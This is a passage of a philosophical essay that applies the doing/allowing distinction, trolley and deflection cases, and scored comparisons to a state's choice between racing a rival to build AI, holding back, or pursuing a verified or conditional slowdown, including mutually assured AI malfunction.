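In each cell the score for racing comes first. Adding T reverses the answer when both courses allow harm, but T would have to exceed 5 to reverse it when both do harm. Several results are so close that a modest error in one estimate would matter as much as the classification.

Racing can prevent the harms in H and T only if it keeps B from gaining a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that it could do this reliably. They placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop the best-funded government hackers. If B can steal whatever A builds, racing still creates the danger of an accident but provides much less protection.

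The foreigners who face domination by B are mostly the same people who might die in an accident with A's system. If T is greater than D, racing makes them safer overall, but that does not show they consent to the risk, just as the benefits of a new medicine do not show that people consent to its risks. A small democracy next to B might well want A to race, while a distant country that B has no interest in might not.

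### Whether racing deflects a danger

Even if racing counts as doing harm, its supporters can try to give harm to foreigners less weight by appealing to Foot's exception for diverting a danger already under way.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, defended a similar exception with the case of a runaway trolley heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Throwing the switch means killing one rather than letting five die, yet Thomson thought it permissible. She suggested that morality contains a *distributive exemption*, which lets people arrange for something that will do harm anyway to harm fewer people. She admitted that she didn't see clearly why there should be such an exemption.

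The exemption does not extend to Kamm's version with five people on each track, where nobody may turn the trolley. Together the two cases suggest that the weight on harm done by deflection is more than 1 but less than 5. If it were 2, and racing were a case of deflection, the verdict in the original example would change to racing, even if racing did harm and restraint only allowed it, because 2D is 4 and pH is 6.

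Concern for one's own side may count for more here too. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker*, McMahan (1994) argued that the presumption against redirecting a threat is weaker than the presumption against creating a new one. He thought a person in danger may perhaps redirect the threat onto someone else if the harm to that person is proportionate. But he was writing about people who save themselves, and he called the wider role of partiality controversial.

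Much depends on whether A deflects an existing threat. Thomson compared two hospital cases. In one, poisonous fumes from the building next door are drifting towards a room with five patients, and someone can divert them to a room with one. She thought diverting them permissible. In the other, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients. Someone can hold it up with a pump, but the pump will release poisonous fumes into another patient's room. She thought using the pump clearly wrong, because it saves the five by exposing the sixth patient to a danger that did not exist before.

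Racing resembles the pump, because B's attack and an accident with A's system are separate dangers. Unless A's system replaces an equally dangerous one, the distributive exemption doesn't cover racing, and k keeps its full value.

Purely defensive measures are easier to justify, even if others suffer from them. Suppose A protects its hospital computers so well that B's hackers attack a neighbouring country's hospitals instead. A's defence is like ducking, which the philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen contrasted with using somebody else as a shield. If a gunman fires at a woman in a queue, she may leap aside even though the bullet will hit the man behind her, but she may not pull him in front of her. McMahan explains that her body would save the man if she stayed put, so by leaping aside she only declines to save him.

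Kamm similarly thinks that someone may protect others by putting a shield around five people in a trolley's path, even knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and hit one person elsewhere. A can therefore protect its hospitals without the extra justification it would need for racing. A's case would be weaker if it had wrongfully provoked B, since McMahan thinks ducking is harder to justify for someone who is to blame for the threat.

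A would come closer to using foreigners as a shield if it put its most tempting targets in a weaker country so that B would strike there first. Racing is less bad than that, because A gains nothing from the presence of the people it endangers, but it is worse than ducking, because A does more than get out of the way.

Even if deflection were permissible, other countries would have no duty to accept it or cooperate. Kamm thinks the person on the side track may send the trolley back, although the bystander was permitted to turn it. He has no duty to give up his life just because someone else may take it to save five. Similarly, a country that A's race endangers could refuse to sell A the machines it needs to make chips, even if A had done nothing wrong by racing.

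Thomson later changed her mind and decided that the bystander must let the five die. One of her reasons was that he would not turn the trolley onto himself if he could, so he may not turn it onto a stranger. If she is right, deflection needs as much justification as other killing, and the argument that A is deflecting a danger would fail even if the description were accurate. Kamm replies that people may sometimes impose sacrifices that nobody would volunteer to make. Citizens may set up a military draft, for example, though none of them would enlist. But she adds that anyone who may impose a sacrifice on others must accept that others may impose the same sacrifice on him. If A's government relied on this reply, it would have to agree that a foreign state in the same position may endanger A's citizens.

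### A slowdown that B joins

All these comparisons assume that A must either race or hold back while B goes ahead. Adding another option can change what is permissible. In Kamm's example, someone may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop the murder, but not if she could also stop it by shooting him in the leg. So even if racing is better than holding back alone, it may be wrong when A can get B to hold back too.

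Suppose A and B agree to slow down and each can check on the other. Holding back would then be less dangerous for A's people, because B would no longer be pulling ahead, but some danger would remain because B might cheat. Say H falls from 3 to 0.5, while racing would still add harms of 2 abroad and 2.5 at home. The combination most favourable to racing is the one in which racing counts as allowing harm and restraint counts as doing it. Even then, the agreement scores 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5 and racing scores 7, so A should keep to the agreement. The same holds in the other three combinations, so with a good enough agreement A no longer needs to know whether it would be doing harm or allowing it.

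In this example the agreement would have to bring H below 0.7, removing more than three quarters of the danger from holding back. That is a demanding standard for *verification*, which is how each side checks whether the other is keeping its promises. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government and the AI industry develop verification methods together and build a data centre that outsiders could fully check. It also recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that US intelligence agencies find ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help. Such monitoring could be useful even to a state whose rival refuses inspections.

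B has refused A's offer of a treaty, but it might accept one that A could not secretly break, or one that did not freeze A's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology. If B will not commit in advance, A can pause on the condition that B soon does the same, and resume if B does not.

A conditional pause limits what A can lose. Suppose the danger from holding back builds up evenly over the two years, and A finds out after four months that B has not slowed down. A has then added 0.5 to the danger at home, which scores 5 in the combination most favourable to racing. If A then races, it adds another 7, for a total of 12. If B does slow down, A avoids both. Pausing is therefore better than racing at once if the chance that B will join is more than 5 in 12, or about 42%. That threshold would fall to about 26% if A could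 discover B's choice in two months, and rise to about 68% if it took a year. Better monitoring therefore lets A try a pause with less confidence that B will join.

These figures assume that racing is as dangerous after the pause as before. It might be less dangerous if A spent the time on safety, or more dangerous if A hurried to catch up.

A condition can also be about the technology rather than the rival. The Institute for Progress suggested treating "pacing" as an if-then rule. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into spreading existing AI more widely, making AI systems safer, or helping society withstand their misuse. AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. For A, the rule would reduce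 H because it would give up speed only in the most dangerous research and would put some of the freed resources into defence. But whether it reduced D enough would depend on where the government set the threshold.

If racing does harm and restraint only allows it, A has trouble enforcing a pause that depends on B. With D at 2 and S at 2.5, racing scores 35 and restraint 6, so racing would be wrong even after B cheated. A threat to resume racing would then be either a bluff or a threat to do wrong. A could instead threaten penalties that do not endanger bystanders, such as economic sanctions or tighter chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong to outweigh the attraction of winning.

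They also discuss a proposal called *mutually assured AI malfunction*, under which states would deter each other from building AI far more capable than people by threatening to sabotage any such project. This might slow both sides without a treaty. But if laboratories became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would be left, and one side could fire after misjudging what was happening in the other's data centre. A would have to estimate the policy's expected harms at home and abroad, as it would for racing, and it could not plausibly claim that it was only allowing the deaths its own missiles caused.
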